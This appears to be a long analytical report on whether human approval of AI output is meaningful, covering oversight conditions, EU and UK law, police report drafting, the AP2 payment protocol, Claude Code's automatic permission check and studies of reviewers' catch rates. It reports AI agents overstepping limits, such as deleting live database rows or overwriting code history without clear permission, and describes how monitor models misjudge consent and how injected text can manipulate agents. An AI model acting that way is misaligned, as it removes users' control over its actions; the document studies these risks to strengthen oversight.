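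An approver who rarely stops anything may still deter carelessness. A junior employee will probably take more trouble over a letter if the manager might read it. A language model doesn't worry about being checked, so any deterrence has to work on the people who choose, set up and instruct it. Occasional checks could be enough. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if staff don't properly understand a quarter of a company's projects, testing them on 17 projects chosen at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one of those projects. If the share is 5%, it takes 90 tests to reach the same chance.

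The record of an approval can also be useful later, if somebody follows it up. Bradbury's lawyer could question Stephan because his name was on the affidavit. But Stephan had already testified in a Florida case in December 2009 that his team did not verify the documents. Six months later, in the Maine District Court case, he said he was still working the same way.

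## The view that approval counts only under certain conditions

People who hold a third view agree that Jeffrey Stephan's signature was nominal, but they think approval can be meaningful. His signature would have meant something if he had seen the loan note, had time to read it and been free to send the affidavit back. On this view, whether an approval counts depends on the signer's situation, which employers and software designers can often change.

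### What the signer needs

The most detailed version of the view comes from a group of psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, and assume that people oversee AI systems mainly to reduce risk. They argue that a person does this effectively if and only if they have four things:

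- causal power, meaning that they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and how to prevent it
- self-control, meaning that they can choose any course open to them and follow it through, which includes being able to keep their attention on the task
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to do the job properly

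Causal power rules out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, but an unattractive option still counts as a real one. By this standard, an employee who would lose their job for refusing to sign a letter still has causal power, unless a colleague would sign it instead. Jarmak (2026) makes a similar distinction for software in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. A reviewer has power only if their rejection blocks the next step, rather than going into a log while the program carries on.

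Self-control depends on the job as well as on willpower. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job in which so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. A reliable system can have the same effect, because it is reasonable to look elsewhere when nothing has gone wrong for months.

Intentions are the hardest condition for a designer to influence. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software might have all the power, knowledge and attention the job needs, and use them to mark down applicants the software ranked highly. Conflicts of interest are more common than malice. A recruiter who must both hire the best candidates and correct unfair rankings may find that these duties conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions,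 but suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. Employers can also make intentions worse by accident. If staff must write a report whenever they overrule the software, some will let mistakes through to avoid the paperwork.

In this account, the first three conditions are also what make a person morally responsible, so a signature alone isn't enough. A signer who couldn't have known about a mistake isn't morally responsible for missing it. They may still be legally liable, and Sterz and colleagues warn against treating the two kinds of responsibility as the same. People's own sense of responsibility seems to depend on similar conditions. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those who had one.

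All four conditions are matters of degree. Sterz and colleagues call someone effective if they are effective enough for the context, and deliberately don't specify how effective that must be. This makes the account flexible, but an organisation and its critics could agree on all four conditions and still disagree about whether a particular approval met them.

### A draft that leaves something out

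Suppose the draft reply tells the patient that her test result is normal and she can stop taking the medicine. That would be good advice for most people with her result, but a specialist noted in her record that she also takes the medicine for a second condition. The draft doesn't mention the note.

The doctor can rewrite or delete the draft, so they have causal power. They may also be well rested and want the best for the patient. But they lack epistemic access, because they don't know about the second condition and nothing in the draft looks wrong. Careful reading would catch a wrong dose or a garbled sentence, but it wouldn't reveal a fact the draft omits.

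A doctor could approve the same bad reply for other reasons. If the note was on the screen but this was the doctor's sixtieth message of the evening, the problem was probably self-control. If the clinic pays doctors for each message they close, the problem may have been the doctor's intentions. Each cause needs a different remedy. Showing the record beside the draft would help a doctor who didn't know about the note, but would do little for one who was too tired to read it.

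The shopper who approved blue shoes instead of red ones also had causal power, since they could have declined the basket. Their intentions were fine too, because they were buying for themselves. Whether they had epistemic access depends on how one reads the term. The word "access" suggests that showing the colour on the screen is enough, but the definition requires sufficient knowledge, which a shopper who didn't notice the colour lacked. A merchant in a dispute would prefer the first reading. AP2's rule that no language model may run the consent screen helps on either reading, because it prevents a model from describing the blue pair as red, but it doesn't ensure that the shopper notices the colour.

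### Three legal tests

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the four conditions. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law may waive this for police and border control.

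Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it only requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to make awareness of automation bias possible, and that people can know about a bias and still have it. Providers also can't control some causes of the bias, such as how an employer organises the work. The employer has a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

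Article 14 would also be of little help in the case of the missing note. Sterz and colleagues observe that the article requires people to understand a system's output but never mentions its input. The doctor could interpret the draft perfectly and still not know which parts of the record the software had used.

None of this is binding yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), an amendment this year postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including some in education and criminal justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

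Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the software decides, so courts have to ask what the employee contributed.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber argued that its software flagged the suspected fraud and two members of a risk team then made the final decision, under internal rules that required them to consider other facts besides the software's findings. The court held that the decisions about three of the drivers were solely automated, because Uber couldn't explain what difference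 the team had made and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had conducted an interview with that driver before making its decision, which made real human involvement plausible.

WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the risk team worked in Kraków, and that Uber failed to show that its review was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently. So the company had to produce evidence that people had followed its written procedure. The consequences fell on Uber rather than the two employees, the reverse of what happens in a moral crumple zone.

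Commentators often group this ruling with two others from the same day, one of them against the ride-hailing company Ola. Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, calls the three the "Robo-Firing case". But the finding about symbolic review concerned Uber's staff. The Ola case, as WageIndicator summarises it, was about drivers' requests for information such as their fraud scores. The GDPR may soon change, but White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that member states agreed their position only in October 2026 and still had to negotiate with the other EU institutions.

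In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers may define by regulation what does or doesn't count. These provisions took effect in February 2026. The Act also relaxed the old rule, so organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

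Ordinary email meets none of the three tests. A mail app isn't normally a high-risk system, and neither a courteous apology, even one that promises a refund by mistake, nor the blue shoes example involves a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The doctor's reply is harder to classify. Advice to stop a medicine can matter more to a patient than a closed account, but it is unclear whether advice she is free to ignore counts as a decision about her. The Act's other rule on human review, which exempts some reviewed text from labelling, has a different purpose.

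### What a police officer signs

An organisation might try to build the conditions into its software. One example is Draft One, which Axon, an American company that makes body cameras and Tasers, launched in 2024. It uses a language model to turn the audio from an officer's camera into a draft police report. The officer fills in the gaps, corrects the text and signs to confirm that it is accurate. Prosecutors may use the report to decide whether to charge someone, and a defence lawyer may question the officer about it months later.

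Unlike the doctor, the officer was present at the events the draft describes, and can notice that it leaves out a knife that nobody mentioned aloud. But they may be reading at the end of a long shift, and a fluent draft may influence what they remember. An officer who used force also has a personal interest in a report that makes the force sound justified, and might leave in a convenient mistake.

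Draft One has an optional setting that tests the officer's attention by inserting obvious errors into the draft, which the officer must find and remove before finishing the report. This is a cruder test than the seeded errors researchers use to measure catch rates, because even someone who is only skimming can notice an absurd sentence. An officer might also stop reading after finding it.

Real mistakes can be absurd too. In Heber City, Utah, a draft contained the claim that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. In 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, announced that they would not accept reports drafted with AI. They gave a more worrying example, an otherwise excellent report that referred to an officer who hadn't been at the scene. To catch that mistake, the signer has to compare the text with what happened,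 and finding a planted absurd error doesn't prove that they did.

California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police to disclose when a report was written wholly or partly with AI. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on. Axon had originally chosen not to store drafts from its report-writing tool. Without the first draft, a defence lawyer who finds a false statement can't tell whether the officer wrote it or the AI wrote it and the officer failed to remove it.

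A stored draft doesn't by itself make the officer more knowledgeable or attentive. It may encourage them to read more carefully, since someone could later see that they changed nothing. But an unchanged draft, like a low rejection rate, is weak evidence of carelessness.

There is little public evidence on whether these safeguards work. The criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial of Draft One with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, and found that the software did not speed up officers' report writing. The trial did not measure whether officers caught the software's mistakes.

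### Deciding before seeing the draft

A more demanding design makes the reviewer form a judgement before seeing the AI's. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency for a first figure or opinion to pull later judgements towards it. Sterz and colleagues describe a judge who sees that software rates a defendant as likely to reoffend. The judge then tends to notice facts that fit the rating, and so learns less from the case file than they could.

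*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) presents a tool for assessing documents such as grant proposals and academic papers, in which reviewers must finish their own evaluation before they see the AI's. The tool then shows the two side by side, highlights the differences, and gives the evidence for each of the AI's points, with extracts from the document. This is meant to let reviewers check the AI's claims without repeating its work. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on one paper and didn't test whether it improved reviewers' judgement. The extracts would also do little to help reviewers notice what the AI missed, since they support only the points it made.

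Experiments on simpler versions have had mixed results. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of making people think before they relied on an AI's advice, one of which asked them to decide first and then let them change their answer. The 199 participants followed wrong advice less often than people who simply saw the AI's answer with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which may discourage companies from adopting them.

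In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording an answer first didn't slow them down. Deciding first seems to make people more independent, which helps only when their own judgement is better than the AI's.

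In another approach, described by Sterz and colleagues, the software produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it, and otherwise a person chooses. For some tasks this gives more accurate results. But the person has to choose from the set, so in the other 5% of cases they can't give the correct answer unless the design lets them reject the whole set.

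For a drafted message, the doctor could decide first without writing the whole reply. They could open the record, type "keep taking it, see me in two weeks", and only then see the draft. They would still make the medical decision and leave most of the wording to the software. This would also deal with the missing note, provided the doctor read the record before typing.

### When checking costs as much as doing

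Critics can object that signers who meet all four conditions may as well have done the work themselves. For example, a doctor who has read the record and decided what to say has already done most of what a reply requires.

Whether approval still saves time depends on how many drafts are usable. Suppose a reply takes three minutes to write and the doctor can use one draft in five, roughly the rate in the New York study. Five drafts then save three minutes of writing, so the doctor saves time only if checking takes less than 36 seconds per draft. That is probably too short to read a patient's record. If four drafts in five are usable, they save 12 minutes, and the doctor can spend up to two minutes and 24 seconds checking each one. Better drafts leave more time for checking, but they give the doctor less reason to check.

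Defenders of the view reply that signers need to meet demanding conditions only where the stakes are high. This follows from defining effectiveness as "effective enough", and Article 14 likewise requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks". A manager who approves a message saying that the shop closes at six needs only to know when it closes. If careful checking takes as much effort as the work itself, that is a reason to stop using AI for the task rather than to accept a careless check.

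The reply works only if someone can identify the high-stakes cases beforehand, and Relins and Birks doubt that this is possible in police work. But some categories are clear before any draft exists. A police department knows whether an incident involved an arrest or the use of force, and could require officers to write their own short account first in those cases. Oklahoma City's police were more cautious when they began using Draft One, and limited it to minor incidents that didn't lead to an arrest.

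## The view that people should approve limits in advance, not each act

People who hold a fourth view want to replace most approvals with decisions made in advance that cover many acts. For example, Oklahoma City's police decided once to limit Draft One to minor incidents, and that limit applied to every later report. Supporters of this view agree that people stop reading when they have too much to approve, and conclude that software should ask them less often. They want people to concentrate on plans, budgets and prohibitions, and leave routine acts to fixed rules or an automatic check.

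The manager of the furniture shop, for example, might let the mail app apologise for late deliveries and offer credits of up to £30 on its own, but forbid it from ever promising a full refund. The manager has to think these rules through only once, and they apply to the five-hundredth email as strictly as to the first.

The saving in time may be small. If a rule had sent the 180 routine drafts in the earlier example automatically, the signer would have had three minutes for each of the other 20, only 45 seconds more than without the rule. It may matter more that the signer would not get into the habit of not reading by tapping "approve" 180 times.

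### Signing a purchase or signing its limits

AP2, the standard for purchases by AI agents, shows how the two kinds of approval differ in practice. In version 0.2's direct mode, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs it, committing to supply those goods at that price. The user sees the basket on a consent screen, confirms their identity, perhaps with a fingerprint, and signs. This creates two mandates, one showing the merchant what the user agreed to buy and the other showing the companies handling the payment that the user agreed to pay for it. Both contain a code computed from the signed basket, so if anyone changes the basket, the code no longer matches and the purchase fails.

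In the autonomous mode, the user signs limits before there is a basket. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, these can include:

- the acceptable products, identified by product code, and the quantity
- the acceptable merchants
- the minimum and maximum price
- the card or account the agent may use
- the dates between which it may pay
- for repeat purchases, how often it may buy and the total budget

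The limits also name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs the final purchase with that key and sends it with the user's signed limits. The merchant's software must test the purchase against every applicable limit, using deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input. It must reject the purchase if it doesn't recognise one of the limits. Unless the user has allowed repeat purchases, the agent may not try a second purchase under the same authority without a receipt showing that the first one failed.

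In one of AP2's samples, the user authorises the agent to buy a particular pair of gold trainers, in women's size 9, from one shop, for up to $200 and within an hour. The agent buys them for $199. With limits this narrow, the user knows almost as much beforehand as they would at checkout.

Limits can also catch a mistake that a person overlooks. If the shopper who approved the blue shoes had instead signed a limit listing only the red pair's product code, the merchant's software would have rejected the blue pair, even if the shopper was tired or distracted.

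### Why a language model may not run the consent screen

AP2 is designed for a language model to do the shopping. It also allows one to communicate for the merchant, but not to run the consent screen. The agent drafts the limits that the user signs. If a language model also controlled the display, the screen might show a limit of $100 when the mandate allowed $1,000. The user's signature would still be valid, and nobody checking it later could tell that the user had seen a different figure.

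AP2's developers assume that nobody can yet reliably prevent outsiders from manipulating a language model through the text it reads, so they treat every model as a potential attacker. This matters even more when the company that supplies the agent keeps the signing key and signs for the user after they consent, which AP2 permits. The company must ensure that the agent can't use the key without going through the consent screen, because otherwise the agent could approve its own purchases.

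The rule ensures that users see what they sign, but not that the limits match what they asked for. A model still has to turn the user's request into limits, and may do it badly. AP2 therefore requires the agent to repeat back what it expects to buy. The user must confirm this before the agent acts alone, so there is still one approval to read carefully.

### Two concert tickets for up to $1,000

In AP2's concert-ticket example, the user wants seats close to the main stage and wants the agent to buy them as soon as tickets go on sale. The user can't approve the exact seats yet, and if they wait until they can, the concert may sell out.

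The number of tickets and the budget are easy to turn into limits. Closeness to the stage is harder, because none of the limits defined in version 0.2 covers it. The agent could list the product codes of suitable seats if the merchant has published them. Developers could also create a new kind of limit, such as "rows 1 to 15", but any merchant whose software didn't recognise it would have to reject the purchase. Or the agent could leave closeness out of the signed limits and try to find good seats, but then two tickets at the back of the hall would meet every limit the user signed.

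Suppose the merchant has seats at $480 near the stage, $350 at the side and $140 at the back. Two seats of any kind cost less than $1,000. If the merchant can't tell which kind the user wants, it can return an error. AP2's *Flow Examples* explains that this error brings the user back to approve the exact purchase. The purchase then continues in the direct mode.

This gives someone other than the user and the agent a chance to notice that the instructions are unclear. But merchants also want to make the sale. The earlier version of AP2 let them either ask the user or supply the cheapest tickets that met the criteria, on the expectation that they would weigh lost sales against returns and unhappy customers. Asking also takes time, and the good seats may be gone before the user answers.

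AP2 recommends that the authority expire as soon as the task allows. If the tickets go on sale at ten on Friday morning, the authority could end at noon. If it lasted until the day of the concert, the agent might buy returned tickets weeks later, after the user had made other plans.

Even if the agent chooses badly, the limits cap the loss at two unwanted tickets and $1,000, whoever bears it. Approving each purchase without looking sets no cap.

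### Plans and single steps

Data from coding agents show how people use both kinds of approval. Claude Code can ask users for permission to run each command, or ask them to approve a plan for the whole task. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Supporters of standing authority can argue from this that people use their judgement when the question is worth their time.

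Other explanations are possible. A plan contains many choices, so users have more to disagree with, and they may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach. Most single commands are harmless and deserve approval, as Anthropic acknowledges. The figures don't show how many bad plans or dangerous commands the users caught.

At these rates, a session with one plan and 50 permission requests would produce an average of 0.39 rejected plans and 1.5 rejected requests. Users would stop more steps than plans, despite rejecting plans at a higher rate, but they would have to look at 50 requests to do it. If they approved only the plan, something else would have to catch the bad steps.

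Many Claude Code users had already approved some commands in advance. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow-rule, which lets the agent run a certain kind of command without asking. But Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command, and that another 43% had rules that were practically as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

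This is evidence that people don't want to approve every step, but not that they will use the attention they save to write careful limits. Someone tired of permission requests may write whatever rule makes the requests stop.

### An automatic check as the default

Anthropic responded by having a second AI model review the agent's actions in place of the user. It introduced this "auto mode" as a preview in March 2026 and made it available to all Claude Code users in July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached them.

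Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the check works. The agent can read files freely and edit files within the project, because users can review and undo those edits. Most other actions go to the second model. It receives what the user has written and what the agent is about to do, but not the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. Its instructions are to treat anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, it should treat a user's "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to make changes.

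When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode also ignores users' very broad allow-rules, because these would let the riskiest commands skip the check.

Anthropic reports that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, including in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The company benefits when customers let its agents work for longer, so outside opinions are useful. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. He was more interested in running agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm. This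 is also a limit set in advance, and it doesn't depend on anyone judging each action correctly. OpenAI was at one point more cautious about its own software, opting out of auto mode for its most powerful version of GPT-5.6, according to Zac Hall of the technology site 9to5Mac.

Auto mode is a looser standing authority than an AP2 mandate. AP2 checks a purchase against a signed list, while auto mode relies on a model's judgement of what the user would have allowed. The model can handle situations that nobody thought to list, but it can be wrong about what the user meant.

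Making auto mode the default raises another problem. Jeroen Vonk, who had chosen the mode for himself months earlier, points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a default also applies to people who have never thought about it. Those people haven't approved any limits. Anthropic wrote more than twenty default rules about what to block, and users may have seen only a notice that the mode had changed. Defenders of the change can reply that most users never chose manual approval either, and that they can return to it with a keyboard shortcut.

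### What the limits leave out

Problems are easier to notice in a finished result than to foresee when writing limits. The concert-goer might not think to require adjacent seats, but would probably see on a seating plan that the two seats were ten rows apart. The furniture shop's rules allow a small credit and forbid full refunds but don't mention replacements, so the mail app could promise the customer a free replacement sofa.

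One reply is to keep the scope narrow by listing what the software may do and sending everything else to a person. If the mail app may only apologise and give a new delivery date, it has no authority to offer a free sofa. AP2's *Agent Authorization* similarly argues that even well-behaved agents need tighter limits than people because their output isn't fully predictable. But narrow limits mean more requests for approval, and too many would bring back the fatigue that standing authority was supposed to prevent. The shop would also need software that can tell whether a draft promises something, which is not always obvious from its wording.

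Defenders can also point out that people often miss what is in front of them, as in the blue shoes example. They can argue that approving limits in advance should be compared with what signers actually catch when they approve each act, not with what they would catch if they read everything.

### When the software misreads an instruction

Limits in plain language also need interpretation. In March 2026, Anthropic tested its automatic check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than an employee wanted. The check missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other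 cases, it treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one later.

The sample is small, and Anthropic has changed the check since then. But at the time, the company had found no rewording of the model's instructions that solved the problem without doing more harm than good. A stricter check would also block more harmless actions than the version Anthropic tested, which wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones.

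AP2 avoids this problem at checkout, because software compares product codes and prices without interpreting sentences. The misreading can still happen earlier, when the agent turns "close to the main stage" into a list of seats. The user can catch it before signing if they know which seats are close.

Serious acts can be reserved, which means that standing authority never covers them and a person must approve each one. This is safer than letting software infer permission from a general instruction. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists actions that Claude Code doesn't approve automatically in any mode. One is using a tool that the user has set to require approval every time. Another is deleting certain critical folders, although users can switch off that safeguard in the mode that skips permission checks. Auto mode is also designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an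 outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### Not knowing what was done

A person who approves only limits may not know what the software has done in their name. A customer might phone the furniture shop to thank the manager for a £30 credit the manager has never heard of. The manager authorised credits of this size, so the shop has little reason to complain, but the customer thinks somebody considered their case. For code, this kind of approval would not meet the Linux kernel's guidelines, which require contributors to understand and defend everything they submit.

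AP2 requires each purchase to be checked against the limits, but only recommends that agents notify users about purchases even when acting alone, and give them a way to see and manage the authority they have granted. These recommendations matter most when the authority lasts a long time. One of AP2's samples allows up to 12 monthly payments, and by the eleventh the user may have forgotten about the arrangement. A receipt is enough for a single pair of tickets. With hundreds of emails, the manager would stop reading individual notifications too, so a weekly summary with a few full examples might work better.

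Some enthusiastic users of auto mode make exceptions for work that goes to other people. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer called Kai who uses it for all his own coding and often runs three or four sessions at once. But when Claude Code reviews a colleague's proposed changes on his behalf, he switches back to manual approval and checks each review himself.

Anthropic gives similar advice in its guide to using Claude in the Chrome browser. For tasks involving money, important files or "messages sent as you", Anthropic advises users to stay close and review what Claude does, or to consider approving each step. That covers the refund email, the doctor's reply and the shoes. But automatic approval is the default in the browser's Cowork side panel, so users who want to approve each step have to change the setting.

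## Do people catch errors before they approve?

Supporters of limits set in advance say that people who approve each action miss much of what they are supposed to stop. Researchers can test this by measuring the catch rate, which is the share of harmful or wrong items that a reviewer stops or corrects. The few direct measurements range from very low to fairly high, depending on what people are checking and how visible the mistakes are.

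### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. As they worked, an AI agent asked them for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

Of 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automatic check, which has since replaced manual approval as the default, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

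The testers added little to what the check caught. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. A person reviewing the commands this check allowed would rarely have made a difference, at least with commands of this kind.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Fatigue can explain only a small part of why testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them even early in a session.

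The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they may have seen little reason to refuse a command if they believed it couldn't do real damage. Developers protecting their own files might do better. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and that usually makes people more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and testers would presumably have missed subtler ones more often.

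Anthropic also looked at sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade how much harm the agent did and whether the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check, the agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. This fits the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

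### Ten thousand approvals

Suppose people review 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. If they catch 13.6% of the harmful ones, they stop about 14 and let 86 through. They let 83 through at the testers' early rate of 17%, and 95 at the late rate of 5%. A check that catches 89% lets 11 through. If it also wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless requests, as an earlier version of Anthropic's check did, it would stop about 40 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

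Before the review, 100 of the 10,000 requests (1%) were harmful. If people approve 97% of all requests, 86 of the 9,700 approved ones are harmful, or about 0.9%. So learning that somebody approved a request should hardly change anyone's opinion of whether it is safe.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users are clicking by reflex. That may be true, but the rate alone doesn't prove it. Suppose 300 of 10,000 requests are harmful. Perfect reviewers would refuse those 300 and approve the rest, which is 97%. Reviewers who read nothing and refused 300 requests at random would also approve 97%, but they would stop only about 9 of the harmful ones. Telling the two groups apart requires knowing which requests were harmful.

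### Doctors who get wrong advice

Doctors did much better than the testers in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, though their task was different. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. Half the physicians had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

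Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given some erroneous advice averaged 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%.

The second group's averages include three cases in which it received sound advice. If it did as well as the first group on those three, its leading diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. The wrong advice made the physicians noticeably less accurate, but they still got most of those cases right.

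The physicians in the trial had to work out a diagnosis and defend it, so the result doesn't measure how often doctors catch errors in finished drafts. A wrong recommendation in the trial did harm only if the physicians adopted it, whereas a drafted reply goes out unless the doctor objects. The doctor can also check the draft for errors without working out a diagnosis. The trial may therefore overstate how well doctors review drafts. However, a doctor who has treated the patient for years knows things that no written case contains, which could help them catch errors.

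Experience helps people resist wrong advice, but not completely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists were accurate 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

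### Drafted replies to patients

Clinicians leave most AI-drafted replies unused, as they did in the New York health system described earlier. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 American studies, seven of them in working clinics, and reported average rates of use no higher than 20%. Use varies widely between groups. In a 2023 pilot at Stanford with 162 clinicians, the primary-care pharmacists used 44% of their drafts and the primary-care nurses used 11%, according to *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024). The drafts didn't save time overall, but clinicians reported feeling less burdened.

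In the Stanford pilot, "using" a draft meant clicking a button to start from it, so the rate doesn't show how much of the draft reached the patient. Other studies suggest that often little of it did. In one that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In another, doctors kept the pleasantries and substantially changed the rest.

In an experiment with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts would have risked severe harm or death if doctors had sent them as written. GPT-4 is now an old model, so current drafts are probably safer, but the figure helps to show why it matters how many drafts doctors use. At 7%, 1,000 drafts would include 70 dangerous ones. If doctors discard 80% of all drafts for unrelated reasons, such as a stilted tone, they discard 56 of the dangerous ones and have to catch only the other 14 by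 reading carefully. If better writing persuades doctors to use 80% of drafts, they have to catch 56. To bring that number back to 14, the share of dangerous drafts would have to fall to 1.75%.

A Dartmouth study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), examined what drafts get wrong by comparing AI drafts with clinicians' replies to about 700 patient messages. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, whereas models without special training or instructions did so in 2%. Those models gave a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. The models were small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, so the best current models may ask more questions.

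In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she constantly felt sick. The AI suggested telling her that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication. A physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant.

Seegmiller and colleagues compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written themselves. Their hospital network didn't allow the models to handle live messages, although the Dartmouth article describes the research as a study of a portal that already uses AI to draft replies. The study therefore shows what clinicians would have to change in the drafts, but not whether they would notice that a question was missing.

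The amount of editing is also a poor measure of error. Seegmiller and colleagues estimated that drafts from the best models would reduce clinicians' editing by 25% to 26%, and that using another clinician's reply as the draft would reduce it by 24%. Clinicians would apparently edit a competent colleague's draft about as much as they would edit the software's.

### Notes written by AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor reviews and signs. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians assessed 356 of their own drafts. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and errors that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected in 5.3%. One draft told a patient to start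 taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed.

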